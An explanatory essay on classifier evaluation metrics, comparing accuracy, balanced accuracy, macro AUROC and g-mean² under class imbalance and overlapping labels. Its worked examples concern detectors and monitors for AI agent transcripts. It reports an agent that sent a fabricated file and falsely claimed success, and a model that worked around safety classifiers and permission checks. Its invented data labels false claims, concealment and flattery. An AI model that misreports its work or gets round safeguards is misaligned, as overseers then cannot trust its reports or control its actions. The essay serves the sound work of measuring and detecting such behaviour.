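# Why multiclass accuracy misleads when classes are unequal or labels overlap, and when macro-averaged AUROC is a better summary

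## Labels, scores and thresholds

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. It might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, chest X-rays by what they show, or conversations with an AI assistant by whether the assistant misled anyone. Its builders test it on items whose correct categories they already know, and they tend to want one number for the result. Most people use accuracy, the share of items sorted correctly. But when nearly all items fall into one category, a classifier can be very accurate and still miss every item in the small categories. And when an item belongs to several categories at once, as an X-ray with two findings does, a scoring scheme that allows only one answer per item can mark a correct answer wrong.

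To avoid the problems caused by unequal classes and overlapping labels, evaluators often ask a separate yes-or-no question for each category. They measure how well the classifier's scores separate the "yes" items from the "no" items, commonly using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and then take the unweighted mean over the categories, called the macro average. Whether this average is a better summary than accuracy depends on the purpose of the evaluation and on how the classifier gets from an item to a decision.

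### From scores to decisions

A classifier usually computes a score for each item, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is a threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores at or above it. In Google's teaching material *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam filter scores two emails 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95, even though the model and its scores are the same.

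scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, treats these as two different problems. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. The library's default for yes-or-no classifiers that output probabilities is to answer "yes" above 0.5, which the manual itself calls far from ideal for most uses. A doctor looking for tumours would rather order some unnecessary further tests than miss a cancer, and so may want to flag patients whose estimated probability is much lower. In the manual's worked case, from an insurance company, the best cut-off turned out to be about 0.02.

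A score need not be a probability. Scores are *calibrated* if they can be read as probabilities, so that about 20% of the items scored 0.2 have the label. Many useful classifiers are not calibrated, but a threshold works just as well on their scores, because it only requires that items with higher scores are more likely to have the label.

With more than two categories, another common rule is to compute one score per category and assign the item to the category with the highest score. This rule uses no threshold and always gives exactly one answer, even if all the scores are low or two of them are nearly tied.

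### One class or any number of labels

Whether the highest score should win depends on the task. In a *multiclass* task, every item belongs to exactly one of several classes, as a piece of fruit might be an apple or a pear. In a *multilabel* task, an item can have any number of labels, including none, as a news article can be about both politics and finance or about neither. scikit-learn's *Multiclass and multioutput algorithms* compares the multilabel task to running one yes-or-no classification per label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates the difference with a picture of the Town Musicians of Bremen, a donkey, dog, cat and rooster from a German fairy tale. No cat-or-dog classifier can label the picture correctly, however good it is, because it has to choose one animal.

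The distinction also affects how the scores are calculated. Google's *Neural networks* runs a picture of a pear through two versions of a small network. The first treats each fruit as a separate yes-or-no question and gives apple 0.34, orange 0.18, pear 0.84 and grape 0.07. Because the questions are separate, the scores need not add up to 1, and here they total 1.43. The second ends in a *softmax*, a function that rescales the outputs so that they always add up to 1, and gives 0.19, 0.12, 0.63 and 0.06. Pear scores highest in both versions. But if the picture showed a bowl of apples and oranges, softmax could not score both fruits above 0.5, even if both were plainly visible. For such pictures, Google rules out softmax and prescribes a separate *logistic regression* for each label, a simple model that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

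When categories overlap, each label needs its own detector, which is a yes-or-no classifier that scores each item for that label alone.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once a detector has a threshold, each item is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. Suppose someone hand-checks 100 transcripts and finds that 20 carry a certain label, so its *prevalence* is 20%. A detector flags 24 of the 100, and 16 of those carry the label.

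| | Carries the label | Does not carry it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 hits (true positives, TP) | 8 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 misses (false negatives, FN) | 72 correct rejections (true negatives, TN) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one part of this table by another.

| Rate | What it is | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
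| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | Share of items with the label that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate (FNR), or miss rate | Share of items with the label that the detector does not flag | FN / (TP + FN) = 4/20 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of items without the label that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) = 8/80 = 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that carry the label | TP / (TP + FP) = 16/24 = 0.67 |
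| Accuracy | Share of all items that the detector gets right | (TP + TN) / all = 88/100 = 0.88 |

TPR and FNR use only the column of items with the label and divide by its total, so they always add up to 1. FPR does the same with the column of items without the label. None of the three depends on the relative sizes of the two columns. Precision and accuracy use both columns, so they can change when the proportions of the sample change, even if the detector treats each kind of item the same way.

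Raising the threshold on the same 100 transcripts makes the detector flag fewer items of both kinds. It might now produce 10 hits, 2 false alarms, 10 misses and 78 correct rejections. TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.50, FPR falls from 0.10 to 0.025, and precision rises to 0.83. The detector now misses half of the cases instead of a fifth, but its accuracy is still (10 + 78)/100 = 0.88 because the six extra misses offset the six fewer false alarms. A detector's *operating point* is its pair of error rates at one chosen threshold, and each useful threshold gives a different operating point.

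### Detectors for AI transcripts

Much of the recent work on such detectors concerns AI *agents*, language models that carry out tasks in many steps by operating software. The user typically sees the agent's final report and little else. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to forward an email containing a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task, and a reader could tell that its report was false only by comparing it with the record of what the software had returned.

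If there were few enough transcripts, people could make that comparison by reading them all. At five minutes each, 10,000 transcripts would take one reader more than 800 hours, and real volumes are far larger. The trade news site SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's automated monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the system.

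These behaviours are also rare in ordinary use, so reading a random sample does not help much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure does not cover false reports of success, which may well be more common. Zhang and colleagues found misleading reports in 0% to 25% of judged runs, depending on the model, but they designed their tasks to put agents under pressure, so those rates should not be used to estimate how often misleading reports occur in normal use.

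One cheap way to build a detector is a *probe*. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and these intermediate numbers are its *activations*. A probe is a simple classifier trained on them. The best-studied kind is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define as a logistic regression on the activations at a single layer and a single token (a word or piece of a word). Write h for that list of activations. The probe's score is

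score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of weights, one per activation, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Training consists of running transcripts with known labels through the language model, recording h for each, and fitting w and b so that transcripts with the label score high and the others low.

Probing leaves the language model unchanged and takes little compute, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) mentions both advantages. Once the activations exist, a linear probe adds one weighted sum per token. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the whole transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that this takes orders of magnitude more compute than their own probes, some of which are considerably more complex than a linear one.

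Zhang and colleagues trained three linear probes, one each for *falsification* (an explicit claim that the record contradicts), *concealment* (omitting a known, material fact that the report should disclose) and *equivocation* (evasive wording about a known problem). They replayed each transcript through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored every token the assistant wrote, and used the highest score for the whole transcript. The activations therefore came from a model reading the transcript, generally not the one that wrote it. A language-model judge assigned the labels by checking reports against the execution record, so the labels concern what an agent reported, not what it intended.

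### An invented example

This section uses an invented collection of 10,000 transcripts of an AI assistant, because real collections of this kind are small or messy and an invented one makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The assistant falsely claims success in 400 transcripts, conceals a known problem in 200, and flatters the user against the facts in 50, for instance by praising a plan it has just found unworkable. The first two behaviours occur together in 100 transcripts, which count towards both the 400 and the 200. In one of these, the assistant may claim that it moved every file and not mention that it overwrote one. No other labels overlap.

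| Labels on the transcript | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| False claim of success only | 300 |
| Concealment only | 100 |
| False claim and concealment | 100 |
| Flattery only | 50 |
| None | 9,450 |
| Total | 10,000 |

So 550 transcripts have at least one label, for a total of 650 labels. The prevalences are 4% for false claims, 2% for concealment and 0.5% for flattery. These are generously high. At 0.01%, the whole collection would hold a single case, which is too few to estimate a miss rate.

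The task is multilabel, and the decision rule matters for the 100 transcripts with two labels. Suppose three detectors score one of these transcripts 0.7 for false claim, 0.6 for concealment and 0.1 for flattery. Taking only the highest score labels the transcript as a false claim and omits the concealment label. Applying a separate threshold of 0.5 to each detector gives the transcript both labels.

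### Comparing methods and deciding on deployment

People evaluate detectors for two different reasons, and one metric rarely suits both. A researcher comparing two ways of training probes has no particular threshold in mind, and a comparison at an arbitrary threshold could favor either one. A measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC, suits that purpose. Someone deciding whether to switch a detector on needs to know how many cases it will miss at the threshold it will use, and how many false alarms somebody will have to read.

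A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most positives at a strict threshold. Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 transcripts containing falsification, or 18.9%. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These detection rates are rough because there were so few positive transcripts. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and each transcript has many turns, so the share of transcripts without falsification that raise at least one alarm could be much higher than 1%.

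For the invented collection, the second kind of evaluator has to work out how many transcripts the detector would flag and how many of those contain a false claim. Suppose the detector from the 100 hand-checked transcripts looks for false claims of success and, at its original threshold, keeps its TPR of 0.80 and its FPR of 0.10. It flags 320 of the 400 transcripts with a false claim and misses 80. It also flags 960 of the 9,600 without one. Reviewers would have 1,280 transcripts to read, and precision would fall from 0.67 in the small sample to 320/1,280, or 0.25. At five minutes per transcript, the reading would take about 107 hours, including 80 hours on transcripts with no false claim.

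## What accuracy and balanced accuracy hide when classes are unequal

Many evaluators would treat the invented collection as a multiclass task and assign each transcript to one of four classes: false claim, concealment, flattery or none. Here, the 100 transcripts with both a false claim and concealment count as false claims, so each loses its correct concealment label. The classes then contain 400, 100, 50 and 9,450 transcripts, respectively.

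A program that always answers "none" gets 9,450 of the 10,000 right, for an accuracy of 94.5%. A useless classifier can therefore have higher accuracy than a useful one, which is called the *accuracy paradox*. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2018) mentions fields such as medical diagnosis in which one class can be 1,000 times rarer than another. At that ratio, always giving the common answer is 99.9% accurate.

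### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

Write n_k for the number of items in class k, N for the total and R_k for the recall of class k, here the share of its items that the classifier puts in that class. The classifier gets n_k × R_k items of class k right, so

accuracy = Σ (n_k / N) × R_k

Each recall counts in proportion to the size of its class. For the four classes here,

accuracy = 0.945 × R(none) + 0.04 × R(false claim) + 0.01 × R(concealment) + 0.005 × R(flattery)

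If a classifier goes from finding no flattery to finding every case, its accuracy rises by half a percentage point. A drop of just over half a point in its recall on "none" cancels that gain.

Now compare two classifiers, X and Y, with the program that always answers "none".

| Class | Transcripts | Always "none" gets right | X gets right | Y gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,450 | 9,450 (100%) | 9,400 (99.5%) | 8,980 (95.0%) |
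| False claim | 400 | 0 | 100 (25%) | 320 (80%) |
| Concealment | 100 | 0 | 10 (10%) | 70 (70%) |
| Flattery | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 (60%) |
| All three problem classes | 550 | 0 | 110 | 420 |
| **Accuracy** | | 94.5% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | 25.0% | 33.6% | 76.3% |

X has the highest accuracy of the three, followed by a program that does not use the transcripts, and then Y. Y classifies 310 more problem transcripts correctly than X does, but it ranks lower because it misclassifies 420 more ordinary ones and accuracy counts all errors equally.

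Some papers report *micro-averaged F1* instead, but it equals accuracy when every item has exactly one class, as Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and the micro-averaged version adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before calculating it. Each wrong answer is a false positive for the class the classifier chose and a false negative for the correct class. The total number of false positives therefore equals the total number of false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of right answers divided by the number of items. For Y, that is 9,400 / (9,400 + 600), or 94.0%.

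The equality no longer holds if the evaluator leaves "none" out of the sums. Suppose X and Y labeled every problem transcript they got wrong as "none". Micro-averaged F1 over the other three classes is then 31.0% for X and 58.3% for Y, so a reader needs to know which classes the figure includes.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight. With K classes,

balanced accuracy = (1/K) × Σ R_k

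Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is (0.995 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0) / 4, or 33.6%, for X and 76.3% for Y. Opitz explains it as the probability that the classifier is right when we pick a class at random and then pick an item at random from that class. It also equals the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were the same size and its recall on each class stayed the same.

A classifier that ignores the items cannot do well on balanced accuracy. If it answers class k with some fixed probability, its recall on class k is that probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average recall over K classes is always 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 25% for four. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a test set that is 99% positive, where always answering "positive" produces an error rate of 1% but a balanced error rate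 of 50%. X's balanced accuracy of 33.6% is 8.6 points above guessing.

Because balanced accuracy is an average, it can still hide a class that the classifier never finds. A classifier with perfect recall on "none", false claims and concealment but zero recall on flattery has a balanced accuracy of 75.0%, about the same as Y's. If that is unacceptable, an evaluator could use the geometric mean of the recalls, one of the variants that Opitz describes. It is zero whenever any recall is zero, so this classifier and X both get 0, while Y gets 75.2%.

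Equal weights also make balanced accuracy depend on small samples. Y's recall on flattery comes from only 50 transcripts, so its standard error is about 7 points, which adds an uncertainty of about 1.7 points to the balanced accuracy. Y's plain accuracy, computed from all 10,000 transcripts, has a standard error of about 0.24 points. The gap between X and Y is far too large for this to matter, but sampling error could easily reverse the ranking of two similar classifiers.

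### The error costs behind each metric

Both metrics are special cases of a more general one, the *expected cost*, as Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows:

expected cost = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij × P_i × R_ij

Here P_i is the share of items in class i, R_ij is the share of those items to which the classifier gives answer j, and c_ij is the penalty for giving that answer. Right answers have no penalty. The formula gives the ordinary error rate, 1 minus accuracy, if every error has a penalty of 1. It gives 1 minus balanced accuracy if an error on an item of class i has a penalty of 1/(K × P_i).

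Ranking classifiers by balanced accuracy weights each error in inverse proportion to the size of its class. In the invented collection, an error on a false-claim transcript counts 23.6 times as much as an error on a "none" transcript. The ratio is 94.5 for concealment and 189 for flattery. Nobody chose these ratios, and they make overlooking flattery eight times as bad as overlooking a false claim of success, though most users would probably consider overlooking the false claim worse. The ratios also depend on how the evaluator collected the data. Another 50 flattery transcripts would halve the ratio for flattery without making flattery any less harmful. For two classes, *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014) gives the implied weight of missing a rare item as 1 divided by its prevalence, which grows without limit as the class shrinks.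 The same paper calls plain accuracy "improper" for class-imbalanced problems because it weights both kinds of error equally however rare the class becomes.

Suppose someone adjusts Y so that it finds 10 more flattery transcripts but also raises 1,000 new false alarms on ordinary ones. The 10 finds add 5.0 points to balanced accuracy and the false alarms subtract 2.6, so balanced accuracy rises from 76.3% to 78.6%. Accuracy drops from 94.0% to 84.1%. At five minutes per transcript, the false alarms give reviewers 83 more hours of reading. Few teams would accept that much extra work to find ten cases of flattery, though some might to find ten cases of sabotage.

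It is often clearer to weight errors by how bad they are. Give a false alarm a weight of 1 and an error on any problem transcript a weight of c. X's errors then total 50 + 440c and Y's total 470 + 130c, so Y has the lower total once c is above about 1.35. A team can choose without an exact value for c if it can judge whether missing a problem is at least slightly worse than reading a harmless transcript.

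Ferrer also recommends dividing the expected cost by the cost of the best constant answer. A result above 1 means that the classifier does worse than always giving that answer. With equal costs, the result is 0.89 for X and 1.09 for Y; with c = 10, it is 0.81 for X and 0.32 for Y. If the two kinds of error did cost the same, accuracy would therefore be correct in ranking Y below a classifier that always answers "none".

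Accuracy is the right metric when all errors are about equally serious and the test set has the same mix of classes as the data the classifier will be used on. Balanced accuracy is right when the recall of each class matters equally, whatever its size, and can also be reasonable when nobody knows what mix to expect. It addresses unequal class sizes but not unequal importance, which *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) lists as a separate problem in a catalogue of pitfalls that experts from more than 60 institutions agreed on.

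### Youden's J and g-mean²

With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (TNR), which is 1 minus the false positive rate. *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing, contains the same information on a different scale:

J = TPR − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, and it always ranks detectors in the same order as balanced accuracy.

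Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for both measures in a common setting where developers use one language model as a judge to estimate how often other models break a rule. If the true rate of violations is x, the reported rate is TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x). The difference between two models' reported rates is therefore J times the difference between their true rates. If the judge has a J of 0.5, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 5.

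Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75) and a higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49). They conclude that A is the right choice. Whether it is depends on how common violations are in the models being compared, because false alarms add noise to the measured gap between models as well as shrinking it. At the error rates these counts give, the gap measured with A is clearly larger relative to its sampling error than the gap measured with B when violation rates are around 30%. The two judges are about even at 8%, and B is slightly ahead at 1%.

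They also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five models. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models in 75.2% of comparisons, against 70.7% for macro F1 (the average of each class's F1), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges had error rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of them were worse than guessing, and the true violation rates ran from 1% to 50%. The advantage of balanced accuracy could be smaller among judges a developer would seriously consider, or for very rare behaviours.

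A third relative, *g-mean²*, multiplies the two rates instead of averaging them:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate has become a common metric in research on whether a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Guessing scores at most 0.25, and a detector that always gives the same answer scores 0. When balanced accuracy is the same, the product is higher if the two rates are closer together. For example, rates of 0.75 and 0.75 give 0.56, while rates of 1.0 and 0.5 give 0.50, and both pairs have a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

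In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues chose g-mean² over F1 because F1 ignores true negatives and treats the two classes differently. One of their tasks was to predict whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens, and the correct answer was "yes" for half the test set. A language-model monitor given a few worked examples answered "yes" to every item, so its accuracy and balanced accuracy were both 50%, and its g-mean² was 0.

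Papers calculate g-mean² in different ways. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the plain product. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a version for experiments in which researchers add a cue to the prompt that points to some answer, then ask the monitor whether the cue influenced the model. Nobody can know this for a single response, since the model might have given the cued answer anyway, but the experiment does give a minimum for the share of cued answers that the cue influenced. If the model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 15% without it, the cue accounts for at least 45/60, or 75%, of the cued answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the cued answers then gets a true positive rate of 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The rate is capped at 1.

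In this version, the true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for responses to prompts without the cue and one for responses where the model saw the cue but did not follow it. If these are 0.98 and 0.50, the true negative rate is 0.70. With a true positive rate of 0.80, g-mean² is 0.56, so a monitor cannot score well just by not flagging responses when there is no cue.

A product of two rates can also mostly reflect just one of them. *Value Leakage* (2026) applies g-mean², the product of the true positive and true negative rates, to models whose own values slant their answers. Both true negative rates were at or near 1 for every model, so the differences in g-mean² came mostly from the true positive rate, which would have been nearly as informative alone.

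### The same scores under a different decision rule

All of these metrics evaluate decisions, so they change when someone changes the rule that turns scores into decisions. Suppose a model gives one transcript 0.90 for none, 0.08 for false claim, 0.015 for concealment and 0.005 for flattery. Choosing the highest score gives the answer "none". Dividing each score by its class's share of the collection gives 0.95, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so the answer becomes "false claim". Subtracting the logarithm of the class frequency from the logarithm of the score ranks the classes the same way. If the scores are calibrated, the first rule maximizes the model's accuracy, and the second maximizes its balanced accuracy.

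The second rule does not make a model better at telling transcripts apart. Dividing by 0.04 multiplies every false-claim score by 25, so the transcripts stay in the same order for that class and its AUROC stays the same. (Rescaling the four results to add up to 1 can change that order, because it multiplies each transcript's scores by a different amount.) X and Y could even be the same model under two such rules, and you could not tell from their recalls.

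Buda and colleagues tried this correction on image classifiers trained on artificially unequal classes. Their test sets had classes of equal size, so accuracy and balanced accuracy were the same. Dividing the outputs by the training frequencies generally improved accuracy, but they point out that it doesn't make the classifier any better at distinguishing between classes. For their main comparisons, they used the AUROC of each class against all the others, averaged over the classes.

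*RadSight* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers asked a model 18 yes-or-no questions, one per disease, about each patient in CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans. They trained the model once on the natural mix of answers, with about 4.2 negatives for every positive, and once on a mix with equal numbers of each. In the table, the second recall on negatives and both balanced accuracies are calculated from the other figures.

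| | Natural training mix | Equal training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.75% | 71.65% |
| Recall on positives | 30.38% | 71.92% |
| Recall on negatives | 96.45% | about 72% |
| Balanced accuracy | about 63% | about 72% |
| Macro-averaged AUROC | 79.69% | 79.04% |

The first model's accuracy is 12 points higher, but it missed about seven in ten positives and never output "yes" for four of the diseases. Its accuracy and two recalls imply that the test questions also had about 4.2 negatives per positive. Answering "no" to every question would therefore have given an accuracy of about 80.8%, 3 points below the first model and 9 points above the second.

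Macro-averaged AUROC barely changed. For the median disease, recall on positives changed by 51.2 points and AUROC by 0.5. Most likely, both models rank patients about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they predict "yes", in which case a lower threshold on the first model would have recovered many of the missed cases. Liu and colleagues avoid generalising, and note that rebalancing can also change what a model learns to rank. As with the falsification probe, AUROC alone doesn't show how many cases the first model missed. Liu and colleagues use macro-averaged AUROC as the primary metric and also report the two recalls at the threshold where J is highest.

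### How papers justify their choice

Most researchers do not explain their choice of metric, even though it changes how X, Y and the constant answer rank. Opitz read 42 papers from the past five years of SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing. Each paper described a classification contest and how the organisers ranked the entries. Only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for the metric, and 14.3% gave a weak one, typically that the classes were imbalanced, without explaining how the metric was supposed to address that. The other papers, 73.8% by his count, gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

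Fewer than a quarter of the papers printed a formula, which matters because some metric names are ambiguous. "Macro F1" can mean the average of the classes' F1 scores, or the F1 computed from precision and recall after each is averaged across classes. The two can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One team in a 2023 contest reported that it had developed its system with one version while the organisers scored entries with the other.

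Even when balanced accuracy is a good choice of metric, it can hide large differences in recall between classes. In a 2017 contest to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked systems by balanced accuracy, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. One of them had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes. The fifth-placed system had a balanced accuracy of 66.9%, but its recalls were much more even (69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%), and it had the highest accuracy of the top eight.

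Opitz advises authors to print the formula, base their argument on the mix of classes they expect in use, and report the recall of every class when there are only a few. Readers can then calculate the accuracy for a different mix, as long as the recall of each class stays the same as in the test. If the three problem classes were ten times rarer than in the invented collection, X would be 99.0% accurate and Y 94.9%, both lower than the 99.45% from answering "none" every time.

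## When one item carries several labels

The comparison of X and Y counted the 100 transcripts with two labels only as false claims, which removed half of the 200 concealment labels before either classifier made a prediction. An evaluator can avoid this by checking whether the classes are mutually exclusive before choosing a metric.

### Testing whether classes exclude each other

The first thing to check is whether one item could satisfy two class definitions. If so, the classes can overlap, whatever their names suggest. BeaverTails is a collection of questions with language-model answers, which annotators labelled for 14 kinds of harm. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report a notable correlation between "Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement" and "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", even though the names sound like opposites. The violence category also covers incitement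 and detailed instructions for crimes, neither of which requires physical force.

The second step is to have annotators mark every label that applies to each item in a sample, with "none" as a permitted answer. Existing single-label data can't show whether items have more than one label, because annotators could record only one per item.

The third step is to count the items that carry both labels in each pair. If two labels are unrelated, and n_a of the N items carry one and n_b carry the other, about n_a × n_b / N items would carry both. For false claims and concealment, this gives 400 × 200 / 10,000 = 8 transcripts, but 100 transcripts in the invented collection carry both. Mutually exclusive labels would never appear together, except through annotation errors.

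When labels are rare, counting how often they occur together is more informative than calculating their correlation. Ji and colleagues found no correlation between animal abuse and misinformation, which annotators marked about 3,900 and 4,200 times in 334,000 annotations. Labels this rare would occur together about 50 times if they were unrelated and never if they were mutually exclusive, but their correlation would only fall from 0 to −0.01, which is easy to mistake for 0.

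In BeaverTails as a whole, overlap is normal. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) lists how often each category occurs. The counts add up to 312,266 harm labels on about 185,000 unsafe annotations, an average of 1.69 each. Allowing only one label per annotation would discard about 127,000 of these labels, or 41%. Neither paper gives counts for pairs, but Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech. If that figure describes the full collection, about 13,000 annotations carry both labels, nearly half of those marked as discrimination.

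Asking about each category separately may also make annotators more consistent. Ji and colleagues first had annotators judge the overall safety of an answer and rank it against others in one pass, which led to serious disagreements. Agreement rose by about 15% after they switched to 14 separate harm judgments and moved the ranking to a later stage, so the separate judgments may not account for the whole improvement.

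How much overlap annotators find also depends on how thoroughly they check for it. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its 50,000-image validation set has been a standard test of image classifiers since 2012. ImageNet's builders searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether that class was present, so each picture got one label even if it showed several things. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes an early attempt to fix this by having annotators choose all the relevant labels for 10,000 of the images from a short list of candidates. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that Shankar and colleagues did something similar for 20,000 images in 2020 and found more than one valid label on roughly 20%.

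The most recent relabelling puts the share at 33.3%, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier efforts. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, attribute the difference to their original instruction to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels depended on each person's patience. The researchers then limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. Transcripts need a similar limit, since almost any report omits something. Zhang and colleagues set one by defining concealment to require that the omitted fact be material.

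### The ceiling that forced labels impose

Suppose annotators may give each transcript only one label and flip a coin for the 100 that need two. They label 50 of these as false claims and 50 as concealment, so the four classes now contain 350 false claims, 150 concealments, 50 cases of flattery and 9,450 transcripts with no problem. A classifier that detects every behaviour perfectly but can give only one answer cannot predict the coin flips, so its score depends on which labels it gives those 100 transcripts.

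| Answer when both behaviours are present | Accuracy | Recall on false claims | Recall on concealment | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false claim" | 99.5% | 350/350 | 100/150 | 91.7% |
| Either, at random (on average) | 99.5% | 325/350 | 125/150 | 94.0% |
| Always "concealment" | 99.5% | 300/350 | 150/150 | 96.4% |

In every row, 50 true answers count as errors. The three classifiers have the same information about the transcripts, yet their balanced accuracies differ by almost 5 points. Accuracy is as high as 99.5% only because most transcripts have no problem to label. On the 550 that do, the best possible accuracy is 500/550, or 90.9%.

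More generally, if m_i labels apply to item i (counting "none" as a label) and annotators pick one of them at random, no classifier can expect an accuracy above

ceiling = (1/N) × Σ 1/m_i

A classifier can beat this ceiling by learning a pattern in the annotators' choices, if there is one. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tested whether classifiers do this. They used image models to propose candidate labels, kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, and had five people judge the candidates for each of the other 24,889 images. About 29% of the re-annotated images had several valid labels, some because ImageNet has duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

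Beyer and colleagues then calculated how often an "unbiased oracle", which picks at random from all the valid labels for an image, would match the original label. For images originally labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, the oracle would match 29.9% of the time. Two leading models of the time scored 71.1%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned patterns in how the images were labelled, and that this accounts for part of the apparent progress on ImageNet. A model could also beat the oracle by naming the most prominent object, if the original labels tended to do the same. But Volkov and colleagues say that the original label typically reflects the search query and often isn't the dominant object, which supports the first explanation.

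Forced labels can therefore change which model looks better. In Volkov and colleagues' results, EffNetV2, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, scores 87.07% on the original validation labels, and SigLIP2-g, a model that relates images to text, scores 86.74%. On the new labels, SigLIP2-g leads with 88.99% to EffNetV2's 88.23%. The general-purpose models gained 5 to 6 points, while the models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2. These gains reflect both allowing several labels per image and correcting mistakes. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. The accuracy figures exclude those images.

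The ceiling can also differ between test sets. Accuracy fell by about 12% on ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected by ImageNet's method. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that many of the new images have several valid labels and that single-label scoring penalises models for correct answers. Beyer and colleagues cite a different explanation, a statistical bias in the collection process. Either way, comparing accuracy on two single-label test sets is risky unless someone has checked that they contain similar amounts of label overlap.

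Both relabelling projects score a model's top answer as correct if it matches any valid label. This removes the unfair penalty, but it still checks only one answer per item. In the invented collection, a classifier that never detected concealment when a false claim was also present would get full marks on all 100 transcripts with both. Volkov and colleagues call this scoring permissive and warn against comparing its results directly with the older single-label figures.

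### Overlap and ordinary confusion

A low score in a single-label task can have causes other than overlapping labels. OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the list's expert ranking with 6,639 reported incidents. Three language models voted to place each incident in one of 20 risk categories or mark it out of scope. Precision ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which concerns attacks on the numerical indexes that applications use to look up documents.

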